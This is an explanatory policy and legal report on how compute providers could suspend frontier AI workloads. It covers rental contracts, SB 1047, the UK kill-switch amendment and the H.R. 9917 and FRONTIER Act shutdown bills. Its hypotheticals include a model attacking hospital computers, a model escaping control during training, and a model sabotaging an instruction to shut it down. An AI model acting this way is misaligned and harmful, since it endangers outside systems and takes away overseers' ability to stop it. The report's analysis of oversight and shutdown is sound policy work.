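# Emergency suspension of AI workloads by compute providers: legal duties, protections and compensation

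## What is a compute provider, and what would suspension involve?

A compute provider is a company that supplies the data-center computing its customers use to train or run AI models. Training is the long process of producing a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for both, and many rent at least some of them.

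When a developer rents computers, the provider that owns them can also stop the developer's work. If a model began to break into other people's computers, the provider could halt it even if the developer would not or could not. A workload is the job that the provider halts, such as a training run or a model serving the public. A suspension is a temporary halt or restriction that the provider can later reverse. Closing the customer's account or deleting its data goes further. Legislators have to decide whether to require suspension in an emergency or only to protect providers that choose to suspend, and the answer depends partly on what providers control and what their contracts already allow.

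Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers should act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks do under money-laundering rules and airlines do when they refuse boarding. One power they had in mind was disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. They counted firms that supply computing only to themselves as providers, so that a developer could not escape oversight by calling its usage internal. This makes sense for record-keeping but helps less in an emergency, because an in-house provider answers to the same management as the developer.

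### How frontier developers obtain computing

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses or plans to use nearly every arrangement on offer.

The most familiar arrangement is cloud rental, in which the provider owns and operates the chips and sells access to them by the hour or under long commitments. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold two-thirds of the market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025). Anthropic has long-term commitments to all three. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, cites reports of a Google deal for up to a million chips and an Amazon deal worth nearly $100 billion. Anthropic also buys from newcomers. It signed a six-year contract with one, Volta, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026).

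In a second arrangement, a partner gives one customer the use of a whole data center. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic the entire capacity of Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis, which SpaceX still owns. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

In colocation, the provider supplies the building, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own chips or leases them from another company. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, in which the company leases chips for dedicated facilities, securing the data-center space early and committing to the chips only once its needs are clearer. A single workload can therefore run on one company's chips in another company's building. A colocation provider can usually cut the power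 or block physical access, but it cannot log in to the machines or stop one job while leaving others running.

Some developers own their data centers. Meta supplies much of its own computing, and xAI, the AI laboratory that SpaceX acquired, runs on a second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to a report on its stock-market filing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In these cases, no independent provider could suspend a workload against the developer's wishes, so an official who wanted it stopped would have to instruct the developer.

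A compute provider may not be impartial about suspending a customer, even if the two are separate companies. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A provider that earns this much from one customer has an obvious reason to leave it running. Amazon has another reason, because it holds Anthropic stock. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly on that holding.

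A provider can also have a commercial incentive to suspend a customer. SpaceX owns a competing AI laboratory, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the company might need Colossus 1 back "if compute gets super tight", as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported. Musk also wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune (2026) pointed out that no such clause appeared in the formal press release. If a competitor held such a broad right, it would be hard to tell whether it was using it to prevent harm or to gain a commercial advantage. The exit terms that Anthropic has disclosed are too slow for an emergency. Cape Fear Advisors reports that either side may leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

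### What the provider can switch off

Suspension covers a range of measures that differ considerably in what they cost and whom they hurt. Heim and colleagues listed several that stop short of a complete cut-off, including slowing access, allotting less computing power and turning off only the workload of concern. The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Step | What the provider does | Effect on the developer | Effect on the model's users |
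|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Reduces the number of chips, their speed or the bandwidth | Training takes longer; the developer can serve fewer requests | Slower answers and tighter usage limits |
| Cutting network access | Blocks traffic into and out of the cluster | Training may continue on data already inside; engineers may lose remote control | The service stops; AI agents lose their connection to outside systems |
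| Pausing with state saved | Stops a job after the software has recorded its progress | Loses time but little finished work | None during a training run; an interruption if the job was serving users |
| Stopping inference | Shuts down the machines that answer requests | Loses revenue, but keeps the model and any separate training run | The model disappears, unless another provider also runs it |
| Powering down | Cuts electricity to the machines or the building | Loses all work since the last saved state, and faces a slower restart | The service stops without warning |

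The order is approximate. For example, if a model is attacking outside computers, cutting the network does more to contain it than a pause would, but leaves it running. If officials are worried about what a model in training might do once it is finished, cutting the network could achieve nothing.

A customer renting 100,000 AI chips at $2.50 an hour each would pay $250,000 an hour, or $6 million a day. Both the number of chips and the price are assumptions, chosen for round figures, and the largest real contracts are well above them. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* gave the price of the SpaceX arrangement in May 2026 as $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day.

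Throttling the assumed customer to half speed for a day wastes $3 million of computing. The cost of stopping a job completely depends heavily on whether it can save its state first. Training software does this by writing a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's current numerical settings and whatever else the run needs to resume. If the customer writes one every hour, an abrupt power cut destroys at most $250,000 of work, on top of the rent for the idle time and the restart. A provider that gives a few minutes' warning can reduce the lost work to almost nothing.

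But the provider often cannot write the checkpoint itself. In a "bare metal" rental, it hands over whole physical machines and the customer runs all the software on them, so an orderly pause requires the customer's cooperation, or at least a system that both sides prepared in advance. Sudden interruption is already routine for customers who buy "spot" capacity, which CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, sells cheaply on terms that let it take the machines back. Those customers have good reason to save their work often. A developer with reserved machines has less reason to prepare for losing them.

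Heim and colleagues judged it "highly feasible" for a provider to cut off an account, since it controls the hardware and does this already. But in 2024 they thought it impossible to cut off one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. They thought providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference using billing records and basic data on how the hardware behaves. A provider acting alone might therefore be able to stop a training run and leave the public service up. It could not reliably pick out one dangerous model among several unless the developer, or an official with inside information, identified the machines running it.

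Contracts can also limit what the provider knows about a workload. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, a bare-metal contract that CoreWeave filed with US securities regulators, bars CoreWeave from looking at the customer's data except where the law requires it. The usage statistics it may collect concern its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and how much of the capacity is in use. CoreWeave can therefore tell that the chips are in use, but it can tell very little about what they are running.

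Suspension by one provider does not necessarily stop the model from running elsewhere. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six infrastructure partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carried a Reuters report on the company's confidential prospectus. A developer with that many suppliers could move its users to a copy of the model at another provider, perhaps within hours. This reduces the harm from a mistaken suspension, but it also means that a justified one may have to involve several companies at once.

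### What contracts already allow

No general rule of US law requires a compute provider to suspend a customer because the customer's AI looks dangerous. Like any other company, a provider must comply with a court order or a valid demand from an agency with authority over it. Otherwise, suspension depends on the provider's contract with the customer, and these contracts vary widely.

AWS's standard contract, last updated in June 2026, gives the company wide latitude. AWS may suspend service "immediately upon notice to you if we reasonably determine" that one of several conditions holds. These include use that "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party", possible liability for AWS or anyone else, suspected fraud and a material breach of the agreement. A model that was attacking strangers' computers would clearly meet the security condition. AWS may also terminate the contract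 to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which as written could include an informal call from an official. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, so the public form is only a rough guide to what a frontier developer would sign.

OpenAI negotiated something close to the reverse. Under its contract, CoreWeave may not suspend service "at any time for any reason" outside a short list of exceptions:

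- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension;
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with oversight authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates;
- planned outages that both sides have agreed;
- force majeure, meaning events beyond a party's control;
- cases under the contract's payment section, and suspensions that OpenAI itself requests under the security standards.

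The exceptions do not include danger to the public or a breach of CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy. When an exception applies, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it, share what it knows about the cause, and keep the interruption as short as possible. If the cause is a court or police order, CoreWeave must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order.

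CoreWeave accepted quite different terms with Meta, another large customer. Their *Master Services Agreement* lets CoreWeave limit or suspend service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" and without liability, for emergency maintenance, for the security of its own systems or those of its suppliers, or to obey a government demand. The discretion is broad, but the grounds for using it protect CoreWeave's network and would help an outsider harmed by the workload only by coincidence.

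Suppose a credible researcher warns a provider that a customer's model is breaking into hospital computers, and no authority has yet issued an order. Under the AWS terms, the provider could suspend immediately if its judgment was reasonable. Under the Meta terms, it would need to find some threat to its own systems. Under the OpenAI terms, suspension would, on the face of the contract, be a breach even if the warning were true. The provider might later persuade a court that public policy excused the breach, but it would have to decide whether to suspend without knowing if that argument would succeed.

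Who bears the rent during a suspension also depends on the contract. Three days' rent on the assumed cluster is $18 million. Under the AWS form, the provider may bill the customer for the suspension period and owes no service credits. Under the OpenAI contract, a permitted suspension cancels the fees, so the provider loses the $18 million unless the suspension followed an official order or demand that resulted solely from OpenAI's own breach.

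The customer's lost income is likely to be larger than the rent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $17.0 billion of revenue, according to figures Cape Fear Advisors drew from Anthropic's amended filing. At that ratio, a customer that spends $6 million a day on computing takes in about $10 million a day in revenue. A customer that thought the suspension was a mistake would want to recover that income as damages for breach of contract, and it might also ask a court to order the provider to restore service.

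How much the customer could recover again depends on the contract terms. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for unavailability of the service, and caps any other liability at the customer's payments over the previous twelve months. For the assumed customer that cap is about $2.2 billion, but the exclusions would leave little to claim. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also excludes lost revenue, except in cases of willful misconduct or gross negligence, and the public copy omits the amount of the general cap. Because a suspension is deliberate, OpenAI's lawyers would certainly argue that suspending service in breach of the contract was willful misconduct. If a court agreed, neither the exclusion nor the cap would protect CoreWeave.

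## Which laws and proposals name compute providers?

A provider bound by terms like those in the OpenAI contract would need a statute to change its legal position. A statute could impose a capability duty, which would require the provider to keep a working means of suspension, whether or not anyone ever uses it. It could impose a suspension duty, which would require the provider to suspend a workload when an official orders it or when the provider learns certain facts. It could also create a safe harbor, which shields a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, and settle who compensates the customer for a mistaken suspension.

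Several bills and policy proposals since 2023 mention compute providers, but most would only require them to identify their customers. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring providers to be able to shut down customers' workloads, but the governor vetoed it. In Britain, members of Parliament proposed letting a minister order a data center to shut down. The shutdown provisions in two federal bills of 2026, H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act, target developers. Almost no bill or proposal addresses the lawsuit between a provider and its customer that might follow a shutdown.

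### California's shutdown clause

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, mostly regulated developers, but one section covered anyone who operated a "computing cluster". The bill defined this as a set of machines that could train AI, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second.

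An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. About 100,000 of them would meet the bill's definition of a computing cluster. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 would be enough. The bill did not specify which arithmetic to count.

The section applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which in most cases meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform that many operations at its theoretical maximum, and roughly a month at realistic speeds. For customers on this scale, the version that the legislature passed in August 2024 required the operator to have written policies and procedures to:

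- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and check again before each further use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and when;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control.

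The final shutdown requirement obliged a cluster operator only to be able to stop a customer's resources. This was easy to meet, because an operator can stop them without knowing what they are running. An earlier draft, from June 2024, defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer that the developer or the cluster operator controlled. A cloud company would have struggled to do that, because it usually cannot tell which model a customer is running.

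SB 1047 did not specify any event or finding that would require a compute provider to use this capability, and it gave no official the power to order a suspension. The bill required developers to describe in their safety protocols the conditions that would call for a full shutdown, but it did not require providers to act on them. A provider that acted anyway would have had no safe harbor, and the customer would have had no right to compensation beyond the terms of its contract.

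The penalties for operators were small. The attorney general could seek up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The customer in the earlier example pays its provider $50,000 in rent every twelve minutes. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which a large provider would probably have taken more seriously than the fines.

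It is also unclear who "operates" a cluster when several companies share the work. A cloud company that owns and manages its machines clearly does. In colocation, the customer runs the machines, so it is arguably the operator. On that reading, a developer using colocation would have had to be able to shut itself down, while the colocation provider, the only independent company on the site, would have had no duty.

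Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. His objection did not concern the cluster clause, but SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later, regulates developers and places no comparable duties on the companies that rent them computers.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024) calls for shutdown capability at compute providers as part of a wider licensing regime. The plan comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for at least twenty years. SB 1047 gave no official the power to order the use of this capability. The plan would, since it also envisages regulators with authority over both developers and their computing.

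### Providers as enforcers

Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for giving compute providers a role in AI regulation. They were concerned that governments were writing rules for frontier AI while relying on developers to report on themselves. Providers already have independent information about their customers and control the computing power those customers need.

One proposal gives compute providers four roles. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about its customers' identities and computing use, which investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks what customers declare, for instance by comparing a developer's report of several small training runs with the actual pattern of use. As an enforcer, it restricts or refuses computing to customers that break the rules.

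Most of the enforcement that Heim and colleagues described would happen before a workload starts. A provider could refuse to supply compute for a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained a license. It could cut off a developer whose license application had failed. It could also write safety conditions into its own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for legislation. Their suggestion closest to an emergency suspension was to limit a suspicious workload during an investigation, much as a bank holds a payment for review.

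The proposal separates verification from enforcement. A provider might restrict a customer because of intelligence from a law enforcement agency, even though its own checks had found nothing, or it might discover a violation and leave the response to the regulator. This separation is useful in an emergency because a provider with a bare-metal contract may be unable to confirm the danger itself and would be acting on someone else's evidence.

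The comparison with banks works better for licensing than for emergencies. A provider can look up whether a developer has a license but not whether a model is dangerous, and it may receive conflicting accounts of the danger from the developer, an outside researcher and the government. Heim and colleagues presented their scheme as a conceptual model and said it was not yet a "comprehensive policy blueprint". They argued for legal obligations on providers but did not set out an emergency trigger, a safe harbor or a compensation system.

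Two of their warnings apply directly to suspension. They warned that a developer could split its work among several providers to avoid attention, and recommended common reporting standards so that regulators could combine the providers' reports and, in an emergency, find every provider involved. They also thought the scheme would need many countries to join, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

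### Federal rules on knowing the customer

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues used the order as their case study and wanted to extend its record-keeping requirements to domestic customers, since an American developer could cause an accident as easily as a foreign one.

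A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have let the department prohibit or restrict cloud accounts belonging to particular foreign persons, or accounts in particular foreign jurisdictions, if it linked them to malicious cyber activity. This would have been a kind of suspension duty, but it depended on the customer's identity and location and would not have applied to an American developer. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the power to restrict accounts rested on a different order, which he had signed in January 2021.

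In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill defined a "covered data center", used for training covered frontier models, in almost the same terms as California's computing cluster, with the same computing capacity (10^20 operations per second) and networking speed.

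The owner of a covered data center would have had to report only the facility's location and the owner's name. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have had to follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreigners. These included collecting details of the customer's ultimate owners and reporting potential customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Anyone who failed to comply with the act would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day, far more than SB 1047 would have imposed on an operator.

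The bill defines a data center as "a set of physically co-located machines", so the duty to report seems to fall on whoever owns the machines. In a colocation building, that could be the developer or a leasing company. The landlord controls the power but might have nothing to report. An official with the resulting list would know where the chips are but might not know whom to call to switch them off.

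S.5616 let the government stop AI models, but only before release. The new office could review a model for up to 90 days and prohibit its deployment if it posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison. But "deploy" meant an action by the developer to give outsiders access to the model. Under that wording, a cloud company that continued to host a prohibited model would not have been deploying it, nor would a developer that used the model only internally.

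The attorney general could have asked a federal court for "appropriate relief" to enforce the act, and the court might have included the provider in an order. Otherwise the bill created no capability duty or suspension duty for providers, and no safe harbor or compensation. It lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress has since considered the Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2025, which would also keep certain customers out, by extending export controls to foreigners who use restricted chips through the cloud.

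### Britain's powers of direction

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on November 12, 2025. The minister Kanishka Narayan explained in committee that it would bring data centers under the country's main cybersecurity regulations, which date from 2018 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*).

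Unlike the American bills, the British bill measures size by a data center's rated IT load, the electrical power available to its computing equipment. The bill as introduced set the threshold at 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a data center that serves only its owner. Any site used for frontier AI would easily exceed either threshold. Because the measure applies to the building, the bill would cover colocation landlords, whom the American definitions may miss, as well as developers that own their data centers. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have let Ofcom, the communications regulator, add smaller data centers whose failure could do serious damage.

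The operator's routine duties cover security and reporting. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), it would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller report within 72 hours and tell the customers probably harmed by the incident. These rules protect the data center and the people who depend on it, so an attack on outsiders by a customer's model may not count as an incident if the data center itself runs normally.

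The bill also lets the Secretary of State, the responsible cabinet minister, give directions to regulated companies for national security purposes. When the government introduced the bill, it gave the examples of ordering an organization to increase its monitoring or to isolate high-risk systems. Isolation could mean cutting a cluster's network access. A company that ignores a direction could be fined £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

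A direction of this kind is an emergency order, a binding instruction that officials can issue before a full hearing. It creates a duty to suspend if the minister demands a suspension. It would also help with the contract problem, because a provider with terms like OpenAI's may suspend service in response to certain legally binding demands. It is unclear how far a direction could apply to a customer's business, because the power comes from a law about protecting the regulated company's own systems. A minister might have to argue that a customer's misbehaving model threatened those systems, or that national security justified applying the direction to the model anyway.

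Members of Parliament worried that the government's directions could be kept secret. In February 2026 an MP asked whether some parliamentary mechanism could examine even directions that the government had to redact for national security, and the minister answered "Yes". Nine days later, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister wrote that the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, but that this might not always be possible. A developer whose workload stopped under an unpublished direction could have trouble finding out why.

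### The British "kill switch" amendments

The government did not want the bill to single out AI. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records that, in committee, the minister resisted amendments on reporting AI incidents, arguing that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government was already dealing with AI risks mainly at the point of use. Labour MP Alex Sobel then proposed a much more specific power. ControlAI worked with him on it, according to the group's page *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, signed the amendment.

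In the UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

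If a publicly available model were breaking into hospitals across Britain, the minister could probably meet this test. But the AI system had to be "used or deployed", which the amendment defined as available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that escaped its developer's control during training, before anyone outside the company had access, would not qualify. The amendment also required a compromise to exist already, so a minister with convincing evidence that an attack was about to begin would have to wait until it did.

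NC12 combined a suspension duty with a demanding capability duty. Regulations would have to require operators of data centers used for AI, including those used only for training, to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, a data center could reopen only once the operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The amendment did not limit how long this could take, although it required the minister to report to Parliament within seven days of giving the order. Shutting down a whole data center would also stop every other customer's workloads.

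The amendment let officials close an operator's premises and turn off its systems if the minister suspected it of neglecting its preparations. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order had no such route. The amendment therefore treated a cooperative operator less generously than one suspected of neglect, which its drafters surely did not intend. It also offered no safe harbor against customers' claims.

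The proposal resurfaced in the House of Lords in September 2026, when Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers, which he called a "vital safety net", to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed the same thing abroad, according to a BBC report (relayed by Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

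The government's argument is good when people in Britain are using models hosted in American data centers, but much weaker when the machines are in Britain. If a model running in a British data center is attacking British hospitals, switching off the machines stops at least that copy, and other countries can deal with theirs. The argument also applies to nearly every national rule on AI, including ones the government supports.

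On October 19, 2026, the UK government proposed an AI amendment of its own. It would help officials find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Learning from an incident is different from stopping one, though better information could support a later decision to suspend workloads.

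The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would take the bill up again on December 7. A shutdown power that the government opposes has little chance of staying in the bill. In June the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a different amendment, on reducing dependence on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). ComplianceHub (2026) expected the bill's main effects only around 2028, after the government had consulted on the detailed regulations.

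### Draft treaties and Chinese law

A treaty could address the British government's complaint that a national shutdown would not affect other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold that defined a covered model in California. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into facilities open to monitoring. Chips whose use inspectors could not verify would have to stay off.

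These rules go far beyond an emergency suspension because they would keep some computing switched off indefinitely, even without evidence that any particular model was dangerous. They would bind governments first, so each country would need a domestic law setting out its compute providers' duties and who bears the cost.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, applies to "network operators", a term broad enough to include cloud companies. An operator that finds a user spreading information prohibited by law must stop the transmission, keep a record and report the matter. The authorities may also restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Either provision could interrupt an AI service, but the operator's duty concerns prohibited content, and the emergency power applies to an area rather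 than a specific workload.

### How the texts compare

The table covers duties and protections for compute providers only. Several of these texts place heavier obligations on developers.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Capability duty | Suspension duty | Safe harbor | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, for resources used by very large customers | No | No | No |
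| *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues | Research proposal | Assumes providers can already cut off accounts | Yes, in outline, to enforce rules on developers | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | Campaign proposal | Yes | Left to the regulator | Not specified | Not specified |
| S.5616 (US Senate) | Lapsed in January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| UK bill, powers of direction | Still before Parliament | Only if a direction demands it | Yes, if a direction demands it | No specific immunity | No specific scheme |
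| UK amendment NC12 | Government rejected the idea | Yes, with equipment and exercises | Yes, on the minister's order | No | Only after officials step in, through the High Court |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Research proposal | Left to each country | Standing limits, which each country would enforce | Left to each country | Left to each country |
| Cybersecurity Law (China) | In force | General emergency planning | Yes, for prohibited content | No specific immunity | No specific scheme |

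## Would shutdown laws aimed at AI developers reach their compute providers?

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a frontier developer to stop a model. Neither bill explicitly assigns duties to compute providers, but a cloud company could fall under either one, depending on what it does with the model and what it knows about the order.

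H.R. 9917 would probably cover a cloud that sells access to a frontier model, but not one that only rents out chips. The FRONTIER Act could bind either kind if it kept a suspended model running after learning of the suspension order. Neither bill would compensate a provider that obeyed an order or give it immunity from its customer's claims.

### Who H.R. 9917 covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) names Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as its sponsor. The bill applies to a "covered entity", a company that meets three conditions:

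- it operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one;
- it makes that technology available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at prevailing US cloud prices. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 17 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The amount of computing needed to reach the threshold rises as prices fall, doubling if the price halves. The bill leaves the calculation to the Secretary and does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price.

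A cloud company that resells a frontier model could easily qualify. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through Bedrock. Such a company runs the model on its own machines and answers customers' requests, which satisfies the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third may depend on accounting, because the bill does not define gross revenue. If customers spend $2 billion a year on a model through one cloud, and the cloud passes 80% of that to the developer, the cloud is far above the threshold if it books the whole amount as revenue but below it if it books only its $400 million commission.

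A cloud provider that only rents out chips can argue that it meets none of the three conditions. It operates computers, while its customer operates the model and offers it to the public. Its income is rent, which it would collect whatever the machines were running. The government could reply that a cluster with a model loaded on it is a system that incorporates the model, and that rent for serving a model is revenue from it. But the government would have to win on all three conditions. The bill's shutdown duty also concerns a covered technology "of such covered entity", a phrase that fits a company's own product much better than its customer's.

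The same company can have both roles. Amazon could be a covered entity for the copies of Claude it sells through Bedrock, and only a supplier of the chips on which Anthropic serves its own customers. An order to Amazon would stop the Bedrock copies, but the Secretary would have to order Anthropic to stop the others.

The Secretary could also change which companies the act covers, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. One factor to consider in these updates is the need to cover companies whose activities could advance AI capabilities in national security, and a supplier of 100,000 AI chips fits that description fairly well. A provider that came under the act this way would probably sue, arguing that the department had written a new definition instead of updating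 the existing one as Congress had asked.

Some developers would also fall outside the bill. A developer that uses its model only internally fails the second condition, and one that has just launched its first model fails the third because it earned nothing from the model in the previous calendar year. An established developer would qualify through its older products, but the bill does not specify whether an order could extend to a model it has not released.

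### What H.R. 9917 would mean for a provider outside it

A covered entity would need the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. After an order, it would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces) and its operating records. The department would then have to verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary.

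When a developer rents computing power, the weights and many of the records are in the provider's data center. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony, and it does not limit that power to covered entities. A provider could have to hand over its usage records even if it had no duty to shut anything down.

The capability duty could also affect providers through their contracts. One event that would allow a shutdown order is a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. If the developer could shut the model down only through its own software, it would then be relying on systems the model had already interfered with. A prudent developer would therefore arrange for its provider to cut the power or the network on request. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave already permits suspensions that OpenAI requests under the security standards, so a developer could make this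 arrangement without new legislation.

A covered entity would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A cloud provider that rented chips to the entity and took no action while it ignored an order would owe nothing, at least at first. But the department could refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a federal court for an injunction. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction also binds outsiders who know about it and are in "active concert or participation" with the defendant, so the provider could then have a legal duty to stop supplying the chips.

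### Who the FRONTIER Act binds

The other July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would extend a similar rule to orders an official could issue without going to court. Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could order a frontier developer to stop or limit its work on a frontier model, whether the developer was still building the model, offering it to others or using it only inside the company. Unlike H.R. 9917, Section 8 clearly covers training runs and models the developer never releases.

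The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Unlike several other parts of the bill, Section 8 has no revenue or spending minimum, so a start-up with one training run of that size would be subject to it.

An order would take effect when the government served it on the developer. It would bind the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns. It would also bind anyone else who has actual notice of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity.

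The affiliate clause matters when a developer and its data centers belong to the same corporate group, as xAI and SpaceX do. The bill defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns the developer directly. This omission is probably a drafting error, since H.R. 9917 uses the ordinary definition, which does not require an intermediary. Even under the literal reading, a parent that ran the data center would struggle to show that it was not acting in concert with its subsidiary.

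For an independent cloud provider, a court would have to decide whether keeping the machines on amounts to participation. Suppose the Secretary orders a developer to pause a training run, and the developer refuses. An official then emails a copy of the order to the cloud provider, which gives it actual notice. If the provider keeps supplying 100,000 chips, the government can argue that it is participating in the development that the order suspended, because the run needs the chips and the provider could withdraw them at any time.

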